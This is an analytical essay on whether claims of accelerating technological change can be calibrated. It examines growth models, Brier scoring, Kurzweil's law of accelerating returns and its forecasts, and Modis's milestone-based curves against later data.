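# Can accelerating technological change be forecast with calibration? The models and their record

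## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Accelerating change is the claim that technological change speeds up over time. As early as 1910, the architect Daniel Burnham told a town planning conference in London that the pace of development had increased immensely within fifty years. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress so rapid that human affairs could not continue in their known form. The best-known later advocates of the idea are the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. LessWrong's *Accelerating change*, a wiki entry on a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, gives the usual argument that change is much faster today than during the Enlightenment, and was much faster then than in prehistory, so it will be faster still in the future.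 Kurzweil has based a law of accelerating returns on this pattern and used it to make dated forecasts.

Phil Goetz, a frequent commenter on LessWrong, asked how anyone could calibrate confident claims that technology is accelerating. This means asking what probability such a claim deserves and which past forecasts could help settle that. Most of the difficulty is in the second question. Nobody can check a forecast about 2045 today, but people can check how earlier forecasts by the same person or method turned out.

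Goetz had already made a related point in 2008, in comments on the blog Overcoming Bias. On 1 December of that year Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory of AI, had argued in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that a process good at improving other processes should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for runaway growth, once someone turns it on itself. He thought progress at a human pace extremely unlikely. Goetz agreed that runaway growth was possible and did not much mind people calling it probable, but he objected to near-certainty. Clever people relying on intuition had reached opposite conclusions, so he wanted equations with specific numbers to support that level of confidence. He asked for a model built from the ground up, with ranges of reasonable values and some validation.

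Goetz also had a substantive reason for doubt, which was his view that effort on a single subject, such as faster chips, tends to bring logarithmic returns. Each further unit of progress multiplies the resources required, so steady progress needs exponentially growing investment. He also pointed out an inconsistency in Yudkowsky's position. If the process would be too jumpy for quantitative prediction, as Yudkowsky held, then nobody can say that it might take an hour or a day but not six months.

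Equations of the kind Goetz wanted now exist. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord works through the mathematics of self-improving AI and finds that growth can outpace any exponential without heading for infinity at a finite date. It reaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation time (the time to go once around the feedback loop) approaches zero rapidly. Goetz had noticed the same parameter in 2008. He wrote that human societies also use their own products to remake themselves, but that their generation times are long and roughly constant, and he had seen nobody adjust the comparison for that. An equation doesn't settle how confident a forecast should be, because someone still has to choose the parameter values and check the output against events.

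### Three claims that share a name

In its weakest sense, "technology is accelerating" means that some measured quantity grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time stays the same. LessWrong's *Technological Forecasting* gives Moore's law as the classic example, with the number of transistors on an integrated circuit doubling every two years. A quantity that starts at x₀ and has doubling time T reaches x₀ · 2^(t/T) after t years. If T is two years, the quantity doubles ten times in twenty years, growing by a factor of 1,024. Each year adds more transistors than the year before, which counts as acceleration in everyday speech, even though the percentage rate stays constant. Arguments about acceleration often arise only because the word can mean either a growing yearly increase or a rising percentage rate.

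A much stronger claim is that the percentage rate itself rises, so the doubling time shrinks. This is superexponential growth, and Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) argue for it in one industry in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology*. World economic output is a longer example. The essay *Hyperbolic growth*, using estimates that the economist Brad DeLong pieced together, puts the first doubling after the year 0 at 1,000 years and the eighth, which ended in 1975, at 15 years. Annual growth rose from about 0.07% to about 4.7%. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that has taken longer.

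Dated predictions about inventions or society are another kind of forecast. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Kurzweil has repeatedly said that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He calls the 2045 event the Singularity and offers an exponential trend as proof that it is coming.

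Exponential growth in a technology does not establish that the economy's growth rate is rising. After 1975, transistor counts kept doubling while the doubling time of world output lengthened, so someone who cited chips in 1995 as evidence that economic growth was speeding up would have been right about the chips but wrong about the economy. Extrapolating even a plain exponential requires care, because its early stretch looks the same as that of an S-curve, which later levels off at a ceiling.

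To turn a trend into a date for an invention, a forecaster must also know how much of the measured quantity the invention requires. Suppose that computing power doubles every two years without fail, but the forecaster is unsure by a factor of 1,000 how much of it human-level speech recognition takes. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so the date is uncertain by about twenty years even though the trend is perfect. Something like this happened to Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009. In the December 2008 discussion *Disappointment in the Future*, one commenter judged that Kurzweil had extrapolated hardware pretty well but had been far too optimistic about software, because he had underestimated how much work a brain does to turn speech into text.

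Then people have to want the technology. Another commenter there sorted the same 31 predictions by type and counted six of seven right on pure technology, but only five of 24 on society and the economy, including half points. This is one reader's informal tally, so it is weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible. A third commenter remarked that dictation software had improved immensely since 1999, but that most people still found a keyboard more useful. *Futurism's Track Record*, a 2014 LessWrong post, argues more broadly that futurists show little ability to foresee long-term social consequences or to tell which working prototypes will make commercial sense.

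Each of these extra conditions makes the dated prediction less likely, because their probabilities multiply. To use invented figures, if a forecaster gives 90% to the trend continuing, 70% to the expected level of hardware being enough if it does, and 50% to wide adoption if both hold, then the forecaster should give the dated prediction about 32%, but a listener who hears only about the trend will be inclined to give it 90%.

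Conversely, a forecaster who names the right year for a device has shown very little about any growth curve, since a lucky guess or knowledge of one company's product plans could have produced the same forecast.

### Calibration, accuracy and the Brier score

Accuracy, in the simple sense, is the share of predictions that come true. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability come true. *Futurist predictions*, a review of several futurists' records, puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, but a forecaster who had given each of those predictions a 7% probability would have been perfectly calibrated. A hit rate therefore can't be used to test calibration unless the forecaster's probabilities were recorded.

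If a forecaster makes ten predictions at 90% confidence and six come true, the accuracy is 60%, which is respectable for claims about the distant future. The calibration is poor, however, because about nine of the ten should have come true. If the predictions were independent and each really had a 90% chance of coming true, bad luck would leave six or fewer correct about 1.3% of the time.

Treating the predictions as independent is a large assumption. Several readers of *Disappointment in the Future* noticed that many of Kurzweil's misses depended on one development, speech recognition. Thirty-one predictions that share a few assumptions provide much less information than thirty-one independent ones, whether the record looks good or bad.

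The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, puts a number on all this. It is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability given to prediction i, and oᵢ is 1 if it came true and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible). In the example, each of the six hits adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the four misses adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.06 + 3.24 = 3.30, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.33. Other forecasters of the same ten events would have scored as follows.

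| Probabilities stated for the ten predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.33 |
| 50% for all ten | 0.25 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.24 |
| 90% for the six that came true, 10% for the other four | 0.01 |

So the confident forecaster does worse than someone who says 50% every time. The forecaster at 60% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't know which six will come true. Calibration alone is therefore a modest achievement, and the last row shows what knowledge of the individual events adds.

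If a forecaster gives every claim the same probability p and a fraction q of the claims come true, the Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². In the example, that is 0.24 + 0.09. The 0.09 comes from overconfidence, and this second term is zero only when p equals q. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe.

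Most claims about acceleration don't state a probability. When one can be inferred, it is often extreme. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes Kurzweil's law as a supposed proof that the Singularity is inevitable, which amounts to a probability of 100%. A forecast made at 100% receives the full penalty of 1 if it is wrong. Because the Singularity is a single event, nobody can compute a frequency from it, so the confidence behind the forecast has to be judged using other forecasts whose dates have already passed.

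Those forecasts need a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether a prediction came true. Without one, the score depends on how the grader interprets the prediction. One commenter in the 2008 discussion scored Kurzweil's list at nine of 31 on a generous reading and two of 31 on a strict one. The score depended largely on whether a cell phone counts as a computer and on the meaning of words like "routinely" and "growing".

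### Why "technology" has no agreed unit

"Technology is accelerating" has the same defect as those predictions, on a larger scale. Speed is an amount of something per year, and nobody has settled what to count. In 2010 a LessWrong user opened the discussion *Is technological change accelerating?* by admitting that they had vaguely assumed it was, then found it very hard to measure. Moore's law tracks only transistors. A cell phone is an improvement in a country with landlines, but a much bigger change where it is the first phone anyone has had. It is also unclear how to compare the jump from a plain cell phone to a smartphone with the arrival of home computers.

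The replies offered several measures of technological change, and they do not agree. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, shows most clearly that the choice of measure matters. By 2010 it had fallen well short of the curve in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, while Moore's law, which is about transistor counts, remained the stock example of exponential growth. Another commenter pointed to world GDP, which appeared to be accelerating, but GDP adds up everything people buy and counts a new invention only through its price. Someone else proposed weighing the machines, since weight is easier to establish than economic impact, but a lighter phone would then count as a decline.

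The most careful proposal was to ask what fraction of the world's economic activity rests on technology that is five years old, or 50, or 500, or 5,000. Its author recognized that a single product can combine technologies of several ages, with no obvious rule for dividing its value among them. In the case of a genetically modified tomato, farming is more than 5,000 years old, tomatoes have been grown in much of the world for only about 500, and the genetic modification might count as five years old or fifty. The grower also ships the tomatoes by air and puts a barcode on each one.

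Counting major inventions requires deciding what counts as major. One participant argued that almost any period looks slow compared with 1890 to 1905, which saw radio, the spread of the car, radioactivity and special relativity. Another responded with lasers, transistors, optical fibre, hard disks and satellites from the middle of the twentieth century. A third thought that the web and the cell phone had mattered as much as radio and the airplane. Each relied on personal judgment of importance, and more data would not have settled the disagreement.

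Even an agreed list of discoveries would not settle how large each one was. Suppose that four discoveries arrive after successive waits of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a decade, and that they add 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a unit of knowledge. The number of discoveries per decade rises, but the knowledge gained per decade, measured over each wait, stays at 1 for the first two and then falls to 0.75 and 0.5.

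The answer also depends on whose technology is measured. Some participants cared only about the best machine in existence, which is the relevant measure if the worry is a single very advanced AI. Others cared about what ordinary households own, and one noted that far fewer people now live with technology fifty years behind the leaders' than did a century or two ago. Old inventions can therefore spread faster while new ones appear more slowly.

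One commenter replied to all of this, half joking, that anyone who defined technology rigorously enough could have a rigorous trendline. Careful work on the question does have to start with a rigorous definition. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, warned that "improvement" would need a lot of restriction before it became useful, and measured it only after restricting it. He found that rates of improvement were nearly constant until the 1830s and radically higher afterwards. That result holds for improvement as he defined it; a count of inventions, or the total weight of the world's machines, might put the break in another decade or show no break.

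## Growth models behind claims of acceleration

Once people agree on a quantity to measure, such as the calculations per second that a dollar buys, a claim of acceleration becomes a claim about the shape of a curve. Most arguments rely on one of four shapes. In the table, x is the quantity, x₀ is its starting value, t is the time since the start, and the other letters are constants.

| Model | Equation | Solution | Doubling time |
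|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dx/dt = rx | x = x₀ · e^(rt) | Constant, at 0.693/r |
| Double exponential | dx/dt = r₀ · e^(gt) · x | x = x₀ · exp[(r₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)] | Shrinks towards zero but never gets there |
| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = ax^(1+b), with b above 0 | x = x₀ · (1 − t/S)^(−1/b) | Shrinks in a straight line and hits zero at the date S |
| Logistic | dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K) | x = K/[1 + (K/x₀ − 1)e^(−rt)] | Starts near 0.693/r and lengthens; no full doubling is left once x passes K/2 |

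In the double exponential, the percentage growth rate grows exponentially at the rate g. If g is zero, the curve is a plain exponential, and if g is negative, it is a Gompertz curve, which levels off at a ceiling. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, names the Gompertz and the logistic as the two S-curves that technology forecasters use most. When the data are noisy, a forecaster may be estimating a g close to zero, and its sign determines whether the forecast accelerates endlessly or levels off.

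The end date of hyperbolic growth takes a few lines of algebra. Dividing both sides of the equation by x^(1+b) and integrating from the start to time t gives

x₀^(−b) − x^(−b) = abt

As x grows, x^(−b) shrinks. It reaches zero, which means that x is infinite, at

S = 1/(ab · x₀^b)

If x grows at a rate proportional to x^(1+b), each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before. For any b above 0, however small, the doubling times add up to a finite total, so x becomes infinite in finite time. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as (n+1)/n and started x at 1, so that x becomes infinite at t = n. This takes one unit of time with an exponent of 2 and ten with an exponent of 1.1. He admitted he had been surprised that setting the exponent to 2 was enough to produce a singularity. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of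 technological singularity*, concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

None of these accelerating curves has a moment of take-off. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) makes this point about the hyperbola, whose growth rate rises smoothly over its whole range. The apparent bend on a graph depends on the scale of the axes, and stretching the vertical axis moves the bend to another year.

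*Machines of Loving Grace* explains that the word "singularity" refers to a point where a function breaks down. Of the four models, only the hyperbola has such a point. Kurzweil accepts that growth rates stay finite in his model and describes the Singularity as the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth. But no phase of an exponential is inherently vertical, so his date has to come from a threshold, such as the year when machines outcompute all human brains. On a logistic curve, *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) places the singularity at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, where growth is fastest and begins to slow.

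### Kurzweil's premises

Kurzweil introduced the law of accelerating returns in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) set it out more fully and added a mathematical model. Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution and argues that both speed up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. Engineers drew the first computers on paper, for example, and now use computers to design new ones.

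He adds that as computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, and that this spending produces a second level of exponential growth on top of the first.

Kurzweil's remaining premise is that when one method reaches its limits and stalls, another takes over. Each method, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip, follows an S-curve, and the overall trend continues as a chain of these curves. He counts five methods in computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the fifth to run out no later than 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

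As evidence, he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. His points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth would form a straight line. He estimated the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year around 2000.

The computer scientist Jim Gray saw a similar pattern in *What Next?* (1999), with doublings every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. Gray and Kurzweil agree that doubling times shortened, but they differ widely on the early rate. From 1910 to 1950, Gray's seven-year doubling time gives growth by a factor of about 50, while Kurzweil's three-year doubling time gives a factor of about 10,000.

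### The source of the second exponential

In Kurzweil's model, feedback between computing power and knowledge alone produces only exponential growth. He writes V for the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, so V = c₁W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, so dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W has a constant doubling time.

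He then brings in N, the money that people spend on computation, and assumes that it too grows exponentially, as c₃ · e^(c₄t). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V:

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t) · W

This is the double exponential, with c₄ in place of g. All of the acceleration comes from growth in spending, and if N stays constant, the equation reduces to the plain exponential.

The 2001 essay gets the solution wrong. Its final formula raises a constant to a multiple of t and then raises the result to another multiple of t. The exponents multiply, which makes it an exponential of t², with a growth rate that rises in a straight line. Kurzweil nevertheless calls it a double exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, corrects this. The slip did not affect his forecasts, because the curve that he fitted to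 twentieth-century machines was a true double exponential from the start:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On the fitted curve, the growth rate of computing power rises 3.4-fold in a century. The model meant to explain the curve makes that growth rate proportional to spending, so spending must also have risen 3.4-fold, or about 1.2% a year. The 2005 appendix puts the resources available for computation at about $1 trillion a year, which implies about $290 billion in 1905, in the same dollars. The most advanced machines at that time were tabulators of the kind that had counted the census. Actual spending must have grown far faster than 1.2% a year, and the growth rate of computing power must have risen much less than in proportion to it. This looks more like the diminishing returns that Goetz expected than like Kurzweil's equation. A defender could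 let c₂ fall over time, but that would add an unexplained trend that nearly cancels the growth in spending.

Spending on computing also cannot outgrow the economy forever. Nagy and colleagues mention an estimate that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years, so some of the added spending may be needed just to keep up the old pace.

The feedback premise is plausible, but it doesn't determine the shape of the growth curve. Suppose knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to W^p. Exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1. If p is one half, W eventually grows like t² and its percentage growth rate falls every year, even though existing knowledge still speeds up the growth of new knowledge. If p is 1.1, W reaches infinity at a finite date.

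Kurzweil works through powers above 1 in the 2005 appendix but rejects them. He argues that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and that the trends so far match a double exponential. *singularity as phase transition* (2011) finds it curious that he derived the hyperbolic result only to dismiss it. His point about infinity is sound but applies only near the end date, so a hyperbola could still describe growth well for decades before some limit interrupted it. He prefers to add a term W · ln W, which he explains as a network effect and which leads back to a double exponential. The model would have an end date if that term used a small power instead of a logarithm, and he offers only a rough argument for the logarithm.

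An exponential trend can arise without feedback. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, W grows like t and V like e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers take over the research and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, the same assumption gives V = 1/(1 − t) in Moravec's units, which is infinite at t = 1. Kurzweil remarks that innovations usually multiply one another's effects, and he calls his own assumption of proportionality conservative. If he had used multiplication in his first equation, he would have derived the finite end date that he rejects.

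### Can "a new paradigm will arrive" be refuted?

The argument relies on the premise about successors to answer the objection that exponential growth always runs into a limit. That premise has some support. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews evidence that short stretches of performance data can look like S-curves while the long-run trend remains exponential. For example, an apparent flattening in optical lithography, the printing of circuits with light, turned out to be temporary. But the long-run trends in that review have constant yearly rates, which count against a rising growth rate even though they support the idea that improvement outlasts particular methods.

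The prediction that a new paradigm will arrive has no deadline. If performance stalls for five years, or even fifteen, a believer can reply that the successor is still maturing. Kurzweil points out that a new paradigm has already replaced the old one at least four times in computing. This is modest evidence, because anyone who picks computing as the example already knows that it kept improving.

A believer in exponential growth can also change the measure. In his talk *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), Kurzweil showed graphs that included processor clock speed and claimed exponential growth with no overall slowing, because new paradigms always arise. Yet Rieber reports in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that the exponential trend in clock speed had broken down in 2004. Chip makers put several processors on each chip, which kept transistor counts rising, and Kurzweil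 usually emphasizes price-performance rather than clock speed.

Computer memory is a harder case for him because the trend slowed in capacity per chip, which is what buyers care about. Rieber cites figures for DRAM, a computer's working memory, whose capacity per chip quadrupled every three years for two decades. From 1998 it took two years to double, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once, and no successor restored the old pace in those years.

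In *celebrating*, a collection of his essays for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2020) gives a testable version of the premise. He writes that by the time one method nears its limit, the next is generally already at work in some niche. For example, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios around 1960, when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes. When an old method slows, an observer can therefore check whether a successor is already in use in a niche. If there is none, the premise has failed in that case.

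A full test would also require the forecaster to state the pace in advance. For example, a forecaster could predict that price-performance will double at least every two years, on average, in every ten-year period up to 2050, a claim that a single slower period would refute.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil claims that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His reason is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If so, the progress made by t years after 2000, in years at the 2000 rate, is

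(10/ln 2) · (2^(t/10) − 1)

This comes to about 14,800 years of progress by 2100. Kurzweil seems to have used a shortcut, counting each whole decade at the rate reached at its end, which gives 20,460. The same shortcut exactly reproduces another of his figures, a century of progress in 25 calendar years, where the formula gives 67 years of progress. He also believes that the doubling time is shrinking, and an average of 9.5 years would bring the total to 20,000. With a doubling time of 20 years, the total would be about 900.

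By 2026 the formula gives about 73 years of progress, with the yearly rate at six times its level in 2000. Whether this has happened depends on how we define a year of progress. The next table applies two reasonable definitions to computing power per dollar. Under the first, a year of progress is however many doublings took place in 2000. Under the second, it is the amount by which computing power per dollar rose in 2000.

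| Assumption | Years of progress by 2026 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's claim, with the rate doubling every decade | 73 | 14,800 |
| Steady two-year doubling time, counting doublings | 26 | 100 |
| Kurzweil's own fitted curve, counting doublings | 31 | 196 |
| Steady two-year doubling time, counting amounts added | 23,600 | 3.2 quadrillion |

Kurzweil claims 20,000 years' worth of progress for this century. If progress is counted in amounts, plain exponential growth would have reached that total before 2026. If it is counted in doublings, even his accelerating curve falls short of his claim for 2100 by a factor of about 75. A growth rate that doubles every decade is also hard to reconcile with his curve for computing, on which the growth rate takes about 57 years to double.

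His own unit is the paradigm shift. He wrote that a paradigm shift then took only a few years and that this time halves every decade. If "a few years" means four, a paradigm shift should take about eight months in 2026 and about a day and a half in 2100. Checking the 2026 figure would require criteria, set around 2000, for what counts as a paradigm shift and when one begins and ends.

The wording has also changed. According to the summary of the 2005 talk, the next 100 years will bring changes equivalent to those of the last 20,000 years, which is a far weaker claim. If the rate doubles every decade, all progress before 2000 adds up to only 14.4 years of progress at the 2000 rate, and the ten years after 2000 would match it.

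The historian Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, argues that another version quickly becomes absurd. In it, progress doubles in 14 years, then again in seven, and so on. These halving intervals do add up to only 28 years, so progress would become infinite in 2028. But that growth is hyperbolic. If the rate instead doubled every decade, successive blocks of 20 years' progress would take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and those intervals have no finite sum.

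### How slowly data separate the models

Suppose one technology doubles every two years. Another also takes two years to double the first time, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The second grows hyperbolically. Its doubling times add up to 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 years, so it reaches infinity after 20 years. If both start at 1, they compare as follows.

| Years elapsed | Shrinking doubling time | Constant doubling time | Ratio |
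|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 8 | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| 8.2 | 32 | 17 | 1.9 |
| 13.0 | 1,024 | 91 | 11 |
| 17.6 | 1.05 million | 441 | 2,400 |

After 8.2 years, two-fifths of the way to the date when the accelerating curve becomes infinite, it differs from a plain exponential with the same starting doubling time by a factor of only about 1.9. Telling the two apart is harder in practice, because the forecaster doesn't know the correct starting doubling time. A plain exponential drawn through the first and last points of the accelerating data would double about every 1.6 years and stay within 26% of the data for all 8.2 years. Extended to year 17.6, it would be too low by a factor of about 600.

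Disagreements over measurement can easily hide a 1.9-fold gap. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports an analysis by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who measured price-performance in two standard ways. Instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, and arithmetic operations on decimal numbers grew tenfold every 7.7 years. Over 8.2 years, the two trends diverge by a factor of 2.5.

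Early logistic data are just as hard to recognize. When a logistic curve starts far below its ceiling, its shortfall from the matching exponential is about equal to the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. Take a technology that starts at a thousandth of its ceiling and at first doubles every two years. After 13.6 years it has grown a hundredfold, reached 10% of its ceiling, and fallen only about 10% below the exponential. A forecaster who extrapolates the exponential will expect another hundredfold improvement in about the next 13 years, when only a tenfold improvement is left. If the ceiling were a hundred times higher, the reading that year would be only about 11% higher, so the data contain almost no information about where the ceiling is.

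Real data series covering a century or more have not settled which growth model fits best. Nagy and colleagues studied six measures of information storage, transmission and computing, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They rejected the plain exponential in all six, but could not tell a hyperbola from a double exponential or from two exponentials joined at a break. On a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters, the joined exponentials beat the hyperbola in five of the six cases, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four. They considered these differences too small to rank the models. The curves were close together over the period covered by the data but diverged widely afterwards, and the estimated dates when the hyperbola would reach infinity were too uncertain to be useful.

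*Discovering a Regularity* (Kott, Perconti and Leslie, 2019) also found little difference in fit between growth curves, using eight centuries of data. It combined the muzzle velocity, range, rate of fire and projectile mass of more than 120 infantry weapons, from longbows to assault rifles, into one index and fitted five curves to it. The plain exponential accounted for 94.2% of the variation. Kurzweil's double exponential accounted for 95.5%, as did an exponential of t², the formula he had printed by mistake. Two exponentials with a break in 1832, a date taken from Lienhard, accounted for 96.1%. These percentages overstate the fit, because the weights in the index were chosen anew for each curve to make the index follow it. Muzzle energy alone followed no regular trend.

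Kurzweil's curve can now be checked against more than twenty years of new data, which test it better than old data. The curve gives about 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000 for 2023. In 2024 he told the radio programme Science Friday that the latest figure was 135 billion per dollar, or 1.35 × 10^14 per $1,000, which is about one-eightieth of the forecast. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a newsletter essay, also finds that his own data fall two orders of magnitude short of the forecast. In the 2001 essay, however, he assumed that the figures from 2000 onwards would count simple neural-network calculations, at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. If the figure he gave in 2024 counts conventional calculations, that assumption would account for the whole gap.

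Some readers of the same chart still see a double exponential. The LessWrong post *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* adds a 2023 graphics card to Kurzweil's plot and finds the old trend essentially intact. The investor Steve Jurvetson, in *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), also says the double exponential has held for 120 years. But he describes a doubling every two years followed by 35 years of doubling every year, which is two plain exponentials joined together. Kurzweil himself told Science Friday that price-performance is "a straight line on a logarithmic graph", which describes the plain exponential he had ruled out in 2001.

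## Lists of historical milestones

The history of computing covers little more than a century, but Kurzweil claims that change has been speeding up since life began. His main evidence is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* that puts the origin of life, stone tools, the wheel and the computer on one line. Each dot represents an event. Its horizontal position shows how many years ago the event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the years by ten.

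Kurzweil's chart plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. One of his sources puts the invention of writing about 4,900 years ago and the next milestone, Greek democracy, about 2,400 years ago, so the dot for writing is 4,900 years across and 2,500 years up. The dots run close to a straight line from billions of years down to decades, which means that each wait between milestones is roughly the same fraction of the time from the earlier milestone to the present.

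*Chart Countdown to Singularity*, Kurzweil's page of references, traces the chart's dates mostly to research papers on fossils and early human culture. Such papers can date an event but can't show that it belongs on the chart. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) had already asked whether such trends come from connecting an arbitrary selection of milestones. Kurzweil (2006) acknowledged that some people accused him of plotting only the points that fit, so he combined 15 lists (14 in that account) by people who were not trying to prove his point and mostly did not discuss acceleration. The lists included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year, and others from the American Museum of Natural History and the Encyclopaedia Britannica. The combined points were more scattered, but he still saw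 a straight line.

### Modis's milestones and his two curves

Those three sources also appear in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, a paper that the forecasting consultant Theodore Modis published in 2002, three years before Kurzweil's book. Modis started with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. After critics objected that the selection could be biased, he gathered twelve outside lists and added one of his own, which gave him 302 dates going back to the big bang.

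He sorted the dates into time buckets that get longer the further back they lie, choosing the widths so that each held one cluster of dates. He used the peak of each cluster as one of 28 "canonical" milestones.

Modis wanted to know how much complexity each milestone had added to the world. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the wait until the next milestone, and then assumed that all 28 were equally important. This gives

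ΔCᵢ = I/ΔTᵢ

where ΔCᵢ is the complexity that milestone i adds, I is the common importance, and ΔTᵢ is the wait until the next milestone. The formula makes added complexity simply the reciprocal of the wait. Nobody measured the complexity of anything, so the curves that Modis fitted contain no information beyond the dates.

He fitted an exponential and a logistic life cycle (the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve), using each milestone's place in the sequence instead of its date. On the exponential curve, the wait between milestones is about 47% as long each time as the one before. These waits add up to a finite total, so the curve is exponential in milestone number but hyperbolic in calendar time. On the logistic curve, the waits shrink to a minimum and then lengthen.

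The 2002 paper dates the next milestones by counting the predicted waits from 2000. A later update by Modis gives dates about five years earlier, which match the same waits counted from 1995, the date of his last milestone (the internet and the sequencing of the human genome).

| Milestone after 1995 | Exponential, from 2000 | Exponential, from 1995 | Logistic, from 2000 | Logistic, from 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
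| First | 2013 | 2008 | 2038 | 2033 |
| Second | 2020 | 2015 | 2083 | 2078 |
| Third | 2023 | 2018 | 2152 | 2147 |
| All the rest | By 2025 | By 2020 | No end date | No end date |

Modis preferred the logistic curve, which had a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential. Each figure is the chance that, if the curve were right, errors of the assumed size would produce a misfit at least as large as the one observed. It is not the probability that the curve is right, and neither figure is low enough to reject its curve.

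The logistic curve fits better, by a margin that would normally be strong evidence for its one extra parameter. But the two curves separate only at the most recent milestones, where there are the fewest data. Modis reports that only Sagan's list and his own covered the twentieth century. When a milestone had only one entry, he arbitrarily assigned it the average error. The choice between endless acceleration and a coming slowdown therefore depended largely on a few dates that he supplied himself.

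### Comparing the dates with events

The exponential fit has failed. It put all future milestones before 2026, the last ones only days apart, which Modis had already called absurd in 2002. Its first few dates are much harder to score. In his update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis wrote that milestones should have appeared in 2008, 2015 and 2018 but that none had. A defender of the exponential could propose the smartphone for 2008 and gene editing for 2015, and nobody can show that this is wrong because no criterion had been set for deciding what is as important as the transistor.

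The logistic forecast has the same problem, because Modis, who made it, also decided what counted as the next milestone and when it happened. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) chooses the emergence of AI in 2023, ten years before his forecast of 2033. That is 28 years after the previous milestone, closer to the logistic forecast of 38 years than to the exponential forecast of 13. Dating the arrival of AI to the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition would make the interval 17 years, closer to the exponential forecast.

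Modis then fitted a new curve to 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, using 128 dates. One of his sources was a list of 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. The new curve puts the next milestone in 2050 or 2052. In 2002 Modis placed the fastest growth in complexity around 1990. The new curve places it three-quarters of the way from the internet milestone to the AI milestone, or around 2016 if one interpolates between their dates. The estimated peak moved forward about 26 years in the 23 years between the papers, and in both it falls close to the time of publication.

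### How a list can create acceleration

Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to fill his calendar slot by slot instead of following the spacing of the events. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) argues that list makers in general do this. Someone today may reduce the sixteenth century to the Reformation but list radio, television, powered flight and transistors separately for the twentieth. Someone in 1600 might have found just as many great events in the previous century.

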